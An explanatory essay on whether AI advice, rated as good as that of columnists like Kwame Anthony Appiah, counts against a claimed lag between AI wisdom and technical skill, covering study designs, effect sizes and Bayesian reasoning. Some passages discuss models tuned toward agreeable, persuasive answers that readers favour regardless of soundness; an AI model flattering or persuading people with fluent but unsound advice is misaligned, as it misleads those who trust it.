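# Language model advice and practical judgment compared with human experts and advisors

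## The claim of a wisdom lag and how advice is compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. People ask them for code and facts, and for advice on marriages, quarrels, jobs and matters of conscience. Since 2023, researchers have compared the models' advice with advice from newspaper columnists, clinicians and ordinary people. In many of these comparisons, readers rated the models' advice at least as highly as the humans'. Other researchers argue that AI's judgment lags behind its technical skill. Whether the ratings are evidence against this claim depends on what wisdom is and what the ratings measure.

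One of the dilemmas in these studies came from a 44-year-old man who wrote to The Ethicist, the New York Times column of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In 15 years together, he had never told his spouse, a doctor who worked long hours, that a trust fund paid him $25,000 a month. He had said he was a consultant. His family had always advised him to keep quiet about the money, but the secret had become hard to bear, and he asked whether to reveal it.

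Appiah urged him to confess and warned him, "don't expect an easy ride" (quoted in YourTango's *Man Asks How To Confess To His Spouse*). He said the spouse would wonder what else had been hidden, and he suggested a couples counsellor. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, gave the same letter to OpenAI's GPT-4, along with one of Appiah's other replies as a sample of his style. GPT-4 also recommended disclosure. It noted that the spouse, a doctor, might have chosen to work less hard if they had known of a safety net, and it ended by consoling him that the spouse's love had grown without any knowledge of the money. It suggested no practical step beyond having the conversation.

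Some of the raters in the study saw both replies to a letter, unlabeled and in random order, and picked the more useful one. Across 20 letters, raters from the general public picked GPT-4's reply about 60 percent of the time. Both replies to the trust fund letter reach the same verdict, so a reader choosing between them is mostly judging warmth, thoroughness and practical detail. That choice is little evidence of whether telling the spouse was the right decision.

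### The claim

The wisdom lag is the claim that AI's wisdom-like abilities (judgment, foresight, moral and strategic insight) trail its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's AI has become smarter but "its wisdom has not kept pace", and suggests this is mainly because models are poor at monitoring and steering their own thinking. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Samuel Johnson, the psychologist who co-led the work, compared AI to a child genius and said nobody would give a toddler the nuclear codes, however clever the child.

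Others ask whether the lag has to happen. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety. One question for the interview was whether the philosophical and strategic competence of the leading models must "lag dangerously behind" their capabilities in coding, mathematics and science. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024) that a system's wisdom might or might not keep up with its general ability, and that the worry is that the world will automate smart actions faster than wise ones. He suggested treating this partly as a problem of differential technological development, which means deliberately advancing some technologies ahead of others.

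Experiments on advice are most relevant to the claim that a wisdom lag exists now, but they test even that claim only indirectly. They compare a system with people, while a lag is a gap between two abilities of the same system. A model could write advice as good as a columnist's and still lag if it outperformed human programmers by a wider margin than it outperformed human advisors.

Comparing one model with another comes closer to testing the claim of a lag. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang et al., 2025), raters judged replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly above its successor GPT-5 on almost every quality, although GPT-5 does better on general benchmarks. A lag would produce roughly this pattern. But the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the same raters ranked the two about equally for overall effectiveness.

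### What wisdom and practical judgment mean

Johnson and colleagues define wisdom by the problems it handles, which they call intractable, meaning that analysis and optimisation cannot settle them. The values at stake may share no common scale, or the choice may change the preferences of the person making it. It may be impossible to list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. The situation may be chaotic, so that small differences at the start greatly change the result, or it may keep changing, or lie far outside anyone's experience. Finding the best answer may also take an infeasible amount of computation.

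On their account, people manage such problems with strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers. They include rules of thumb, stories that explain a situation and predict how it will unfold, and formal procedures such as a medical risk score. These answers conflict, as with "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". Metacognitive strategies manage the conflict by seeking missing information, choosing between strategies that disagree, and checking whether the result makes sense.

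Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who recognises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms and consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes the colleague's knowledge less useful in this case, and then adopts his view. Her medical knowledge supplies object-level strategies, but they consider her wise because of how she handles the limits of that knowledge.

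The trust fund letter fits this definition fairly well. "Be honest with your spouse" and "keep family money private" are reasonable rules of thumb, but here they conflict. The husband cannot put a probability on his spouse's reaction, and he has no common measure for comparing his family's wishes with his marriage. A wise advisor would also notice what the letter leaves out, such as how the couple has shared expenses.

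Because the definition concerns how a person arrives at an answer, Johnson and colleagues hold that any test of machine wisdom must judge the reasoning as well as the result. Whether readers like a reply would be only part of the evidence.

Cotton-Barratt's working definition of wisdom is "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors", which concerns results over a longer period. His example of being smart but unwise is a plan in which each step is a clever choice given the one before, but the steps together lose sight of the purpose and end up working against it. He adds that it takes wisdom to notice when an old way of dividing up the world contains a bad assumption. A system could fail by this standard even if every paragraph it wrote was sensible, and a rater who reads one reply to one letter could not catch the failure.

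Practical judgment is the part of wisdom used to work out what to do in a particular situation when no rule or formula settles the answer. Advice columns call for it, and it is the part of wisdom that the experiments come closest to measuring. The question put to Dai was about philosophy and strategy, where the long-run future may be at stake and there are few precedents. Good advice about a marriage is some evidence of competence in those areas, but it is an assumption that the skill carries over, and studies in which people rate replies to letters have not tested it.

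### How the studies compare advice

Most personal dilemmas have no established correct answer. Terwiesch and Meincke would ideally have asked the letter writers whether the advice was useful, but the letters are anonymous, so they asked strangers to imagine facing the dilemma. Other studies also use strangers in place of the people seeking advice, though the strangers' tasks vary.

In a scale-rating design, raters score each piece of advice, often from 1 to 7. The scores give some idea of how good the advice is in absolute terms. Terwiesch and Meincke's panel of academics and clergy gave both Appiah and GPT-4 about 4.9 out of 7. Raters can also score different qualities separately. Kumar and colleagues asked about effectiveness, clarity, respect, fit to the person, willingness to ask the same source again, and whether the reply was meant more to please than to guide.

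People use rating scales differently, and averaging their scores hides disagreement. Terwiesch and Meincke point out that averaging penalises controversial advice. A reply that one reader scores 7 and another scores 1 averages 4, so it ranks below a bland reply that everyone scores 5, though it may be far more useful to the right person.

In a forced-choice comparison, the rater picks the better of two texts. This can detect differences that rating scales miss, because the same person sees both texts. It does not show how much better the chosen text is, or whether either text is good. If every rater found one reply only slightly better than the other, 100 percent of them would still choose it.

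The wording of the question also affects the comparison. Kumar and colleagues had raters rank the same four replies twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for benefit to the person over the following months. The models' lead over the human comments was larger for long-term benefit, which the raters could only guess at.

Either design can be blind or labelled. In a blind condition, raters do not know whether a person or a model wrote the text, so their ratings reflect the text alone. In a labelled condition, ratings also reflect attitudes to the source, which matter in real life because people who consult a chatbot know they are doing so. *Me vs. the machine?* isolated the effect of the label by showing everyone the same ChatGPT advice, but telling some readers that ChatGPT had written it and others that an online worker had. Readers who believed it came from ChatGPT rated it less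 effective, lower in quality and less authentic.

Raters still guess who wrote the advice when its source is hidden. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians could not tell GPT-4's advice from that of a Swedish newspaper's experts, yet they gave higher marks to whatever they believed an expert had written. People can also prefer a text in a blind comparison without preferring its source. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, found that 77 percent of participants still wanted a human to answer their own questions.

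Lay raters resemble the people who will read the advice, but they may miss subtle flaws in a model's reasoning, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) warn in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the journal version of the Ethicist study. Experts should catch more of these flaws, but they are expensive and few. In the original study, the 12 academics and clergy in the forced-choice condition made 110 choices in total, too few to distinguish a modest preference from chance.

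The "experts" in a comparison may also have limited expertise. Kumar and colleagues recruited teachers, coaches, counsellors and human resources staff through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they concede that these raters may not technically be experts. For the hardest questions, there may be no experts at all. A later Forethought interview covered whether people could even recognise an AI that was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work above one's own level.

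Outcome studies measure what people do, or how they fare, after receiving advice, instead of using raters. Ideally, researchers randomly assign people to one source of advice or another and follow both groups for months. This is the only design that tests whether advice works, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge its absence from their own research, which recorded immediate preferences.

Outcome studies still have trouble measuring wisdom. People ignore advice or follow only part of it. Some of the benefit may come from writing the problem down, regardless of who answers. The large errors that Cotton-Barratt's definition refers to are rare and can take years to show, so a study lasting a few weeks will miss most of them.

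### From percentages to effect sizes

Forced-choice studies report percentages, while scale studies often report an effect size, d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. A conversion puts them on one footing. Suppose that the perceived quality of the models' advice and of the human advice both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and that the models' average is higher by d × σ. Draw one piece of advice at random from each group. The difference between the two also follows a normal distribution, with average d × σ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances of independent draws add. The chance that the model's piece beats the human's is the chance that this difference is above zero:

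P = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Statisticians call P the probability of superiority. Solving for d gives d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P).

Meincke and colleagues report that lay raters chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 59.6 percent of the time. This corresponds to an effect size of about d = 0.34 (Φ⁻¹(0.596) × √2), between the conventional marks for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). With a large effect of d = 0.89, the better group wins about 74 percent of comparisons, and the weaker group still wins about one in four.

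Kumar and colleagues also report a probability of superiority, but they compute it from rankings of four replies, two from models and two from humans. Each model's score therefore depends partly on how it ranks against the other model. A model that always ranked above both human replies, and above the other model half the time, would score only 83 percent, so these figures do not directly measure the gap between models and people.

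The other caution is that rating scales and forced choices can give different results for the same texts. Terwiesch and Meincke's lay raters gave Appiah an average of 5.05 and GPT-4 an average of 5.06, a d of roughly 0.01, which would predict an even split in a forced choice. The actual choices implied a d of 0.34. Some difference is expected, because comparing two replies to the same letter cancels out both the letter's difficulty and the rater's own harshness, which shrinks the spread and enlarges d. But that cannot turn a difference of a hundredth of a point into a 60 percent preference.

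Chance probably accounts for some of the rest. For all raters together, Meincke and colleagues estimate the scale difference at d = 0.08, with a 95 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.30. The full group's 57 percent preference converts to about d = 0.25, which is inside that interval. Seeing two replies side by side may also draw attention to polish and completeness, whose absence a reader with only one reply would not notice.

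Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their raters judged the substance of the advice and the smoothness of its wording together. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah's own explanation was that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average" through its broad training. Terwiesch also told Scientific American that GPT-4 "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah".

People may prefer the models' advice because it is good, which would suggest that AI's practical judgment has kept up, at least on everyday dilemmas. But the models may instead have learned to imitate how wise advice sounds, in which case the ratings would reflect fluency and wouldn't show that the models' judgment is reliable in new cases.

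## The view that the results count against a wisdom lag

The case for taking the ratings at face value has three premises, and different authors defend different parts of it.

1. Advising people on their dilemmas is a central exercise of wisdom.
2. Readers who do not know the source rate the models' advice as highly as an expert's, and those readers have included ethicists and clergy.
3. Blind ratings are a reasonable test of advice.

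If all three are true, AI has not lagged in this part of wisdom.

It is hard to dispute that giving advice is central to wisdom. People call someone wise largely because their advice is worth having, and the letters to The Ethicist fit Johnson and colleagues' account of problems that need wisdom. The case against a wisdom lag covers only everyday advice, though, not philosophy or national strategy.

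GPT-4's tie with the columnist Appiah is only indirect evidence about whether a model's wisdom lags behind its technical ability, but defenders of this view can strengthen it with dates. The version of GPT-4 that tied with him dates from March 2023, when no language model could do the job of a professional programmer or settle an open problem in mathematics. If the readers were right, expert-level advice came before expert-level technical work, the opposite order from a wisdom lag.

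### Why models might be good at advice

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, says language models have "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations" because a person can take in only so many books and social experiences, while a model's training covers much of the internet. He adds that the models reason about morality far better than the average person. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* contains the more cautious claim that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

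Rudolf Laine made a more detailed argument along these lines. His essays won the top prize in the competition that Cotton-Barratt announced, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. They start from a distinction between two ways of solving a problem, which he took from Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*.

Direct optimisation means searching through the alternatives when the problem arrives. Given a problem x and a set of possible answers Y, the system estimates how good each answer would be, r(x, y), and picks the best:

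f(x) = argmax r(x, y), over all y in Y

A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before each move works this way. Amortised optimisation means doing most of the work beforehand. The system distils a large store of past cases into a function g, whose parameters φ hold what it has learned, and then simply applies the function to each new problem:

f(x) = g(x; φ)

An example is a chess program that has learned from millions of games and picks a move immediately. This is called "amortised" because the computation used for learning is spread over every later use.

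Laine then claims that a lot of wisdom is amortised. People associate intelligence with youth, speed and novelty, and wisdom with age, slowness and the lessons of experience. One of his examples is manioc, a South American root that slowly poisons people who do not prepare it in a particular, laborious way. A clever person who saw no reason for the extra steps could skip them, save hours of work and fall ill twenty years later without finding out why. The traditional method comes from many people's trial and error, and following it is wiser than reasoning from scratch.

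The same idea explains why wisdom helps with large decisions. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion versions, too many to compare one by one. A planner needs a sense of which kinds of plan tend to go well, and that sense comes mostly from past cases.

Language models are products of amortised optimisation, since training distils an enormous body of human writing into a fixed set of parameters. According to the rumoured figures that Laine used, training GPT-4 took as much computation as generating about 20 billion word fragments. If wisdom and language models are both mostly distilled experience, then models might be wiser than they are intelligent. Laine accepted only part of this conclusion. He thought that models already served many people as a wise guru, but that their wisdom was shallower than a person's and that they were bad at weighing evidence.

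The competition's judges disagreed about the theory. The philosopher Bradford Saad thought the distinction does a lot to explain how intelligence and wisdom differ. David Manley, also a philosopher, objected that people can follow a tradition wisely or superstitiously, and that both involve distilled experience. He thought the wise person knows why the tradition deserves trust and whether it still applies. He also pointed out that some practices survive because they spread easily, even though they do their followers no good.

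Illness shaped the manioc tradition, so the tradition carries information about what makes people ill. Most written advice carries much less information about results. A columnist's archive contains hundreds of replies but few reports of what happened next. Developers then tune models towards answers that people like, and Terwiesch and Meincke concede that GPT-4's strong ratings may partly reflect training for agreeableness. A model may therefore have learned what people consider good advice, which only partly overlaps with advice that works.

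### Reasoning models and machine-found proofs

Laine wrote in 2024, when models did little computation for each answer. The reasoning models that spread in 2025 write out long chains of intermediate steps, trying and abandoning alternatives before they answer. Developers train them partly on problems whose answers a computer can check. This adds a good deal of direct search to the distilled experience, and in 2026 models found proofs for mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Laine had predicted that models would add the most search where results are easy to judge, and so more in mathematics than in business decisions or philosophy. He was right about the direction. He also noted that models had not yet been the main source of even a modest research breakthrough, which is no longer true.

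These developments weaken the inference that models should be wiser than they are intelligent. Models can now improve at technical tasks by a method that is mostly unavailable for advice, because a computer can check a proof but there is no comparable check for a reply to a husband with a secret trust fund. A wisdom lag could therefore have developed since 2023 even if none existed then. GPT-5 was rated no better than GPT-4o as an advisor, which is consistent with that possibility.

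Defenders of the models can reply, using Laine's own theory, that search works badly without distilled judgment to guide it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, searched through possible moves, but it relied on one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. A model that finds a hard proof presumably needs a similar sense of which approaches are worth pursuing, and Laine counts this "research taste" as a form of wisdom. The proofs are then evidence of some wisdom as well as technical skill. However, failed attempts are easy to detect in mathematics, and it is unknown whether this wisdom carries over to marriages and careers. Laine's argument still gives a reason to expect sensible everyday judgment from models, but not to expect that judgment to be ahead of their technical skill.

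### Whether people can recognise good advice

Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that he stopped reading Appiah's column after the experiment because he might as well ask ChatGPT, and that everyone now has access to "the highest quality ethical advice". His evidence, a tie with one columnist over 20 letters, does not support so strong a claim. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above the same column's. Both findings concern how good the advice seemed to its readers.

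Terwiesch and Meincke raise an objection to their own study, which is that random ratings would also have produced a tie. They answer that the raters spent a reasonable time on the task, and that the lay raters preferred one side when they had to choose. That preference shows that the lay raters were responding to something in the texts, but it is evidence about the quality of the advice only if people can recognise better advice than they could write.

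The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. Many readers, for example, can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's work is very good, though they could not do it themselves. The essay uses this premise to support a plan called the "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AI systems until the systems are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on, so that each generation has to judge work only slightly above its own level.

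The ratings of advice also depend on readers being able to recognize better advice than they could write. If they couldn't, all advice above their own level would look equally good to them. Appiah and GPT-4 would tie whenever both were above that level, even if one was far wiser, so a tie would not show that their advice was equally good. Terwiesch and Meincke rely on the same ability when they suggest that a reader may be better served by two replies, one worth 7 out of 7 and one worth 1, than by a single reply worth 5. They say the reader can ignore the bad reply, but this requires the reader to recognize which one is bad.

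The premise is plausible for much everyday advice. Someone too upset to think of a sensible plan can often recognise one that a friend suggests. Parfit is a weaker example than he seems, because his readers have his reputation and decades of published criticism to guide them, while a person reading an anonymous 330-word reply has neither. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that, beyond some level, people may be no better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it, and that equally skilled reasoners may never agree.

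Laine also describes wisdom as hard to verify. The essay *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* goes further, arguing that wise intuitions are easy to communicate but hard to justify, so people have to take them on faith. If that is right, readers are less able to check a model's advice the more it resembles wisdom in Laine's sense, so the argument that models should be wise weakens the argument that ratings would reveal their wisdom.

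Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that crowd workers reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. The panel of academics and clergy is the best answer to this objection, but they also worked fairly quickly. The experts who chose between two replies took a median of 39 minutes over about ten letters, or roughly four minutes per letter. That is little more than the time needed to read the 800 or so words once.

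Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, offer evidence that depends less on readers' taste. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Strong models' free-form answers had covered only about 60 to 75 percent of those points. Zhu and Lazar considered this comparison unfair, because no single essay mentions everything relevant, so they asked the models to write lists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models' lists captured 83 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44 percent of the philosophers' points were too specific under the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting those points raised the models' average score on their original answers from 71 to 89.

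This is good evidence that models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence about their judgment. AI models did the marking and the rewriting. The models' lists also included many points missing from the philosophers' lists, but a large share of these concerned the form of a good analysis, such as balanced framing and connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers more often added points about effects on someone's career or reputation. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method does not test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the weighing of considerations, which is what someone with a dilemma most needs.

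LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model by current standards, captured 81 percent of the philosophers' points. Even small models seem to learn moral knowledge easily from text, as Laine's account would suggest. But scores barely rise between this model and the best ones, while technical skill rises enormously, so the scores cannot show whether judgment has kept up.

### The reply to the charge of imitation

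Human advisors also learn from other people's words, which is one reply to critics who say that models only imitate the way wise people write. For example, Appiah consulted a scholar of Jewish law for a reply about an inheritance, which Terwiesch and Meincke gave to GPT-4 as a sample of his work. People don't think less of his advice for that, and they can judge the reply without knowing how his brain produced it. Terwiesch and Meincke accept the description of GPT-4 as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability, but say that the output matters for their purpose and how the technology works does not.

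Philosophers proposed a test on this principle long before ChatGPT. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes this comparative Moral Turing Test, in which a judge decides which answers are morally better rather than which come from a machine. The machine passes if its answers are at least as good as the human's.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, answer with an analogy. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would not be competent at mathematics, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. But systems whose training began with predicting human text have now proved theorems that no human had proved, so learning from imperfect human writing evidently does not confine a model to human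 errors. Training on answers that a computer could mark helped those systems get past human errors, though, and little advice can be marked that way.

The reply from parity is correct that good advice is still good if it comes from imitation, but this does not help anyone tell whether a piece of advice is good, or whether the next piece will be. Terwiesch and Meincke compare GPT-4 to the epidemiological models of the Covid-19 pandemic, which were useful without any understanding of suffering. However, anyone could compare those models' forecasts with later infections. Similarly, people trust a human advisor because of a record of advice that turned out well, and a single well-written letter is only a small part of such a record.

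Anyone who judges models by their output therefore has to accept tests other than readers' approval. Researchers can test whether readers are reasonable judges by checking if they notice flaws in well-worded advice. They can also evaluate models without relying on readers' opinions, by using judgment tests with an answer key, rewording a dilemma to see whether the model's verdict changes, or tracking how people fare after taking the advice.

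## The view that the results leave the lag standing

Critics who think the ratings don't refute the wisdom lag make two arguments, often without separating them. The first, the imitation argument, is that models have learned the form of good advice without the skill, and that readers reward the form. The second, the wrong-test argument, is that models do have the skill, but letters about marriages and money are easy for them because their training text is full of such letters. The lag that worries people such as Wei Dai concerns strategic and philosophical questions that have no precedent and give no feedback.

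Evidence against one of these arguments may not weaken the other. If a model gave sound advice on a thousand strange family dilemmas that nobody had written about, that would seriously weaken the imitation argument but not the wrong-test argument. The two are also hard to combine, because people who make the imitation argument deny that models have the skill, while people who make the wrong-test argument accept that they do.

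### Fluent imitation

Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its "cultural average", which suggests imitation. Terwiesch agreed with him and told Knowledge at Wharton that models had become good at finding people's "sweet spots".

If persuasiveness explains the result, the ratings are weak evidence of good advice, because a persuasive reply can be rated higher even when its advice is worse. If the replies reflect a cultural average, the ratings are harder to interpret. Averaging many people's independent guesses tends to cancel their individual mistakes, so an average of what a culture thinks about secrets in marriage might be decent advice, perhaps better than most friends would give. But averaging won't cancel a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and readers from the same culture will probably miss it too. They may rate the advice highly partly because it matches what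 they already think.

Much of GPT-4's reply to the husband with the trust fund sounds like an average, including the statements that trust is the foundation of any resilient relationship and that money does not buy happiness. But the reply also includes the point that a hard-working doctor might have chosen shorter hours, which depends on the facts of this marriage. Neither part of Appiah's explanation accounts well for that point.

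The experiment also required GPT-4 to imitate the form of Appiah's replies. Terwiesch and Meincke told it that it was an ethicist with a very specific writing style, and they revised their instructions extensively until its replies matched his in length and paragraphing. This was reasonable, because raters might otherwise have responded to length. But it meant that GPT-4 was writing in a form that a skilled columnist had developed, and the study cannot show how raters would have judged its advice without that help.

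In Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, a writer who has studied how people moralise risky behaviour argues that people do not always recognise good advice. In one experiment described in the essay, people learning a word-search game did no better with advice from top scorers than with advice from low scorers. In another, students about to go on a speed date read either a profile of the person they would meet or another student's account of the activity. The students expected the profile to be more useful, but those who read the account more accurately predicted how their own date would go.

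The speed-dating result is more relevant than the word game, because people misjudged which information would help them. The word game is weaker evidence against the models. If the best performers give no better advice than weak ones, a model's lack of lived experience may not matter much, and matching a celebrated ethicist may not be much of an achievement either. Neither experiment involved a moral dilemma. The essay also says that people who share a moral problem often want closeness more than instruction, which may well be true but isn't evidence about the model's judgment.

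Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go much further and argue that models do not make judgments at all. A model gives each possible next word a probability based on the text so far, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. They describe this as a random walk across a graph of words. On their account, the walk distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones but not true from false, so what looks like a conclusion is just the place where the walk stopped.

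They list seven areas in which this process differs from human judgment: grounding in perception, parsing of the situation, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and values. They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that readers feel they have an answer without having made a judgment. They think people are prone to it because fluency and confidence are usually fair signs of competence in a human speaker. In a classic mock-trial study, for example, jurors found more confident witnesses more credible.

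The part about readers is plausible, and researchers can test it. The part about models is too general to separate a good advisor from a bad one, because every language model produces text by picking the next word, including the models that found new mathematical proofs in 2026. It also leaves open how the model arrives at its probabilities. To favour the correct next step in an unfamiliar proof, a model needs something that tracks whether the step is valid, and it might need something similar to favour the right advice. Some of the seven differences are also smaller in a study of letters. Appiah could not hear the husband's tone of voice or see his face either, although he had a lifetime of dealing with people to help him read the letter.

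A more careful version of the argument comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, who proposed a way of testing moral competence in Nature. UAB Reporter (2026) describes the proposal through one of its co-authors, the philosopher Joshua May, who distinguishes moral performance, or producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, or producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. It is hard to tell competence from imitation because models have absorbed most of the moral test questions that experts have written, along with the experts' commentary, so a model that answers well may be recalling what it has read.

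The researchers therefore want new questions that models have not seen, designed so that models cannot succeed by guessing which answer the questioner wants. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a family in which a father also becomes a half-brother. A model that matched the story to familiar ones would presumably raise the usual objections to incest, whether or not they applied. The researchers also want to vary the details of each case. Deceiving a spouse is more acceptable if it is part of a surprise party, but the day of the week should not matter. In the trust fund letter, the argument about a hidden safety net should be much weaker if the spouse were already retired, but changing the husband's age from 44 to 45 should make no difference.

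Seth Lazar, the philosopher who wrote Cosmos Institute's essay on frontier models and ethics, reports that distracting details barely changed which morally relevant features the models identified in written cases. He concedes that the test may have been too easy to distinguish between good models. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence but says future ones might, so evidence could overturn his version of the imitation argument.

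### How much a win should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, which gives the size of the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies, makes the imitation argument more precise. Call real practical judgment R, mere imitation I, and a win in blind ratings W. Then:

P(R | W) = P(W | R) P(R) / [P(W | R) P(R) + P(W | I) P(I)]

The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a person starts out thinking R and I equally likely, at 0.5 each. A model with real judgment would win the ratings with probability 0.9. A fluent imitator would win with probability 0.8, because readers like polish. After a win, the probability of real judgment is:

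0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The win in the ratings raises this person's confidence that the model has real judgment from 50 percent to 53. Suppose the model instead passes a harder test, such as a set of unseen cases designed to mislead it, which a model with real judgment would pass with probability 0.7 and an imitator with probability 0.2. The same calculation, again starting from 50 percent, gives 0.35 / 0.45, or about 78 percent. Passing the harder test is much stronger evidence, even though a model with real judgment would fail it 30 percent of the time. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.125 for the ratings and 3.5 for the harder test.

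More rating studies would help less than one might expect, because their results aren't independent. Ten independent wins would multiply the odds by 1.125 ten times, or by about 3.2, and raise the probability to 76 percent. But if polished writing misleads readers in one study, it will probably mislead readers in the next, and then the tenth win adds very little to the first nine.

The ratings could still have been evidence against the models. On the same numbers, a model with real judgment loses 10 percent of the time and a model that imitates it loses 20 percent. A loss would therefore have lowered the probability of real judgment from 50 percent to 33 percent, a larger change than the win produced.

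The conclusion depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.8, which a defender of the models can reasonably dispute. If imitation without judgment would win only half the time, a win raises the probability of real judgment to 64 percent. The best way to estimate the figure is to give readers bad advice in good prose and count how often they prefer it. The choice between R and I is also a simplification, because a model could have sound judgment about some matters and only imitate it on others.

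### Everyday dilemmas as the wrong test

Terwiesch and Meincke note that centuries of argument about ethical dilemmas have left millions of books and articles for models to learn from. GPT-4 cannot have memorised Appiah's replies, because its training data ended in September 2021 and the letters date from May to August 2023. But most of the problems in the letters are old. One man had hidden a past relationship from his wife, someone else had cut off an unpleasant father, and a group of four friends had two concert tickets to share. Another letter concerned a college department chair who was considering ChatGPT for administrative work. ChatGPT did not exist when the training data ended, but whether to acknowledge help is a familiar question.

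Dai explains why skill might not spread from such problems to harder ones in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a post from around the start of 2024. At the time, image generators produced good landscapes but drew people with six fingers. Dai compared the difficulty of hands with the difficulty of philosophy. In both cases, good training data was too scarce and made up a small share of the total. But people could photograph more hands, understood how a hand works, and could see at a glance when a picture was wrong, while philosophy has none of these advantages. On Dai's criteria, everyday advice is closer to the landscapes, since good examples are plentiful and most adults have some idea of what sensible advice looks like.

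Dai expected AI-generated hands to improve eventually, and he later noted that they had become much better, although the leading models of early 2025 still could not count fingers in a picture. Shown eight fingers, three of them answered ten and ChatGPT answered twelve. The analogy has held up for hands, but, as Dai argued, it is much harder to check for philosophy.

One commenter on the same post suggested that the landscapes might have been as faulty as the hands, and that people are less sensitive to a misshapen hill than to a misshapen thumb. Dai replied that the models' skills were still lopsided compared with a person's, because no human artist who could paint such landscapes would draw such hands. The commenter's suggestion also matters for advice, because readers probably notice at once when a reply is rude or absurd, but may not notice when it leaves out the most important consideration.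 If so, the ratings would overstate the quality of the models' advice even on familiar ground.

Dai's larger fear is a false sense of security. When he wrote, almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy, and this protected people from its mistakes. He warned that if AI "seemingly got better, but didn't really", many more people might trust it, and it could be hard to talk them out of it. Favourable ratings of AI advice could encourage this misplaced trust. Some writers already want to rely on AI for much more than letters. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, argues for handing important decisions to AI, partly because it might be better at philosophy than people are.

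Another commenter thought the danger was small because people would easily notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and would not give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI as a mathematician if it were bad at mathematics. The comparison is weak, because a computer can check a mathematical proof. Dai answered that developers might optimise AIs for persuasion, leaving people with no defence against bad but convincing philosophical arguments. He also feared that people would use new technology to lock in their present values permanently. These are reasons to be careful about trusting AI with such questions even if its philosophy turned out to be good, but they are not evidence that it is bad.

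Others doubt that a lag in philosophy would last. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, describes one central task of philosophy as extending concepts to cases that existing practice does not settle, such as whether pigs may be used in medical experiments. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI will probably acquire this ability by default, though perhaps later than people need it. He worries more about whether AI will be disposed to use it in ways that people would endorse. He also suspects that part of this kind of philosophy is particular to humans and has no objectively correct answer, so an AI could reason very well and still extend a concept such as manipulation in a way that people would reject.

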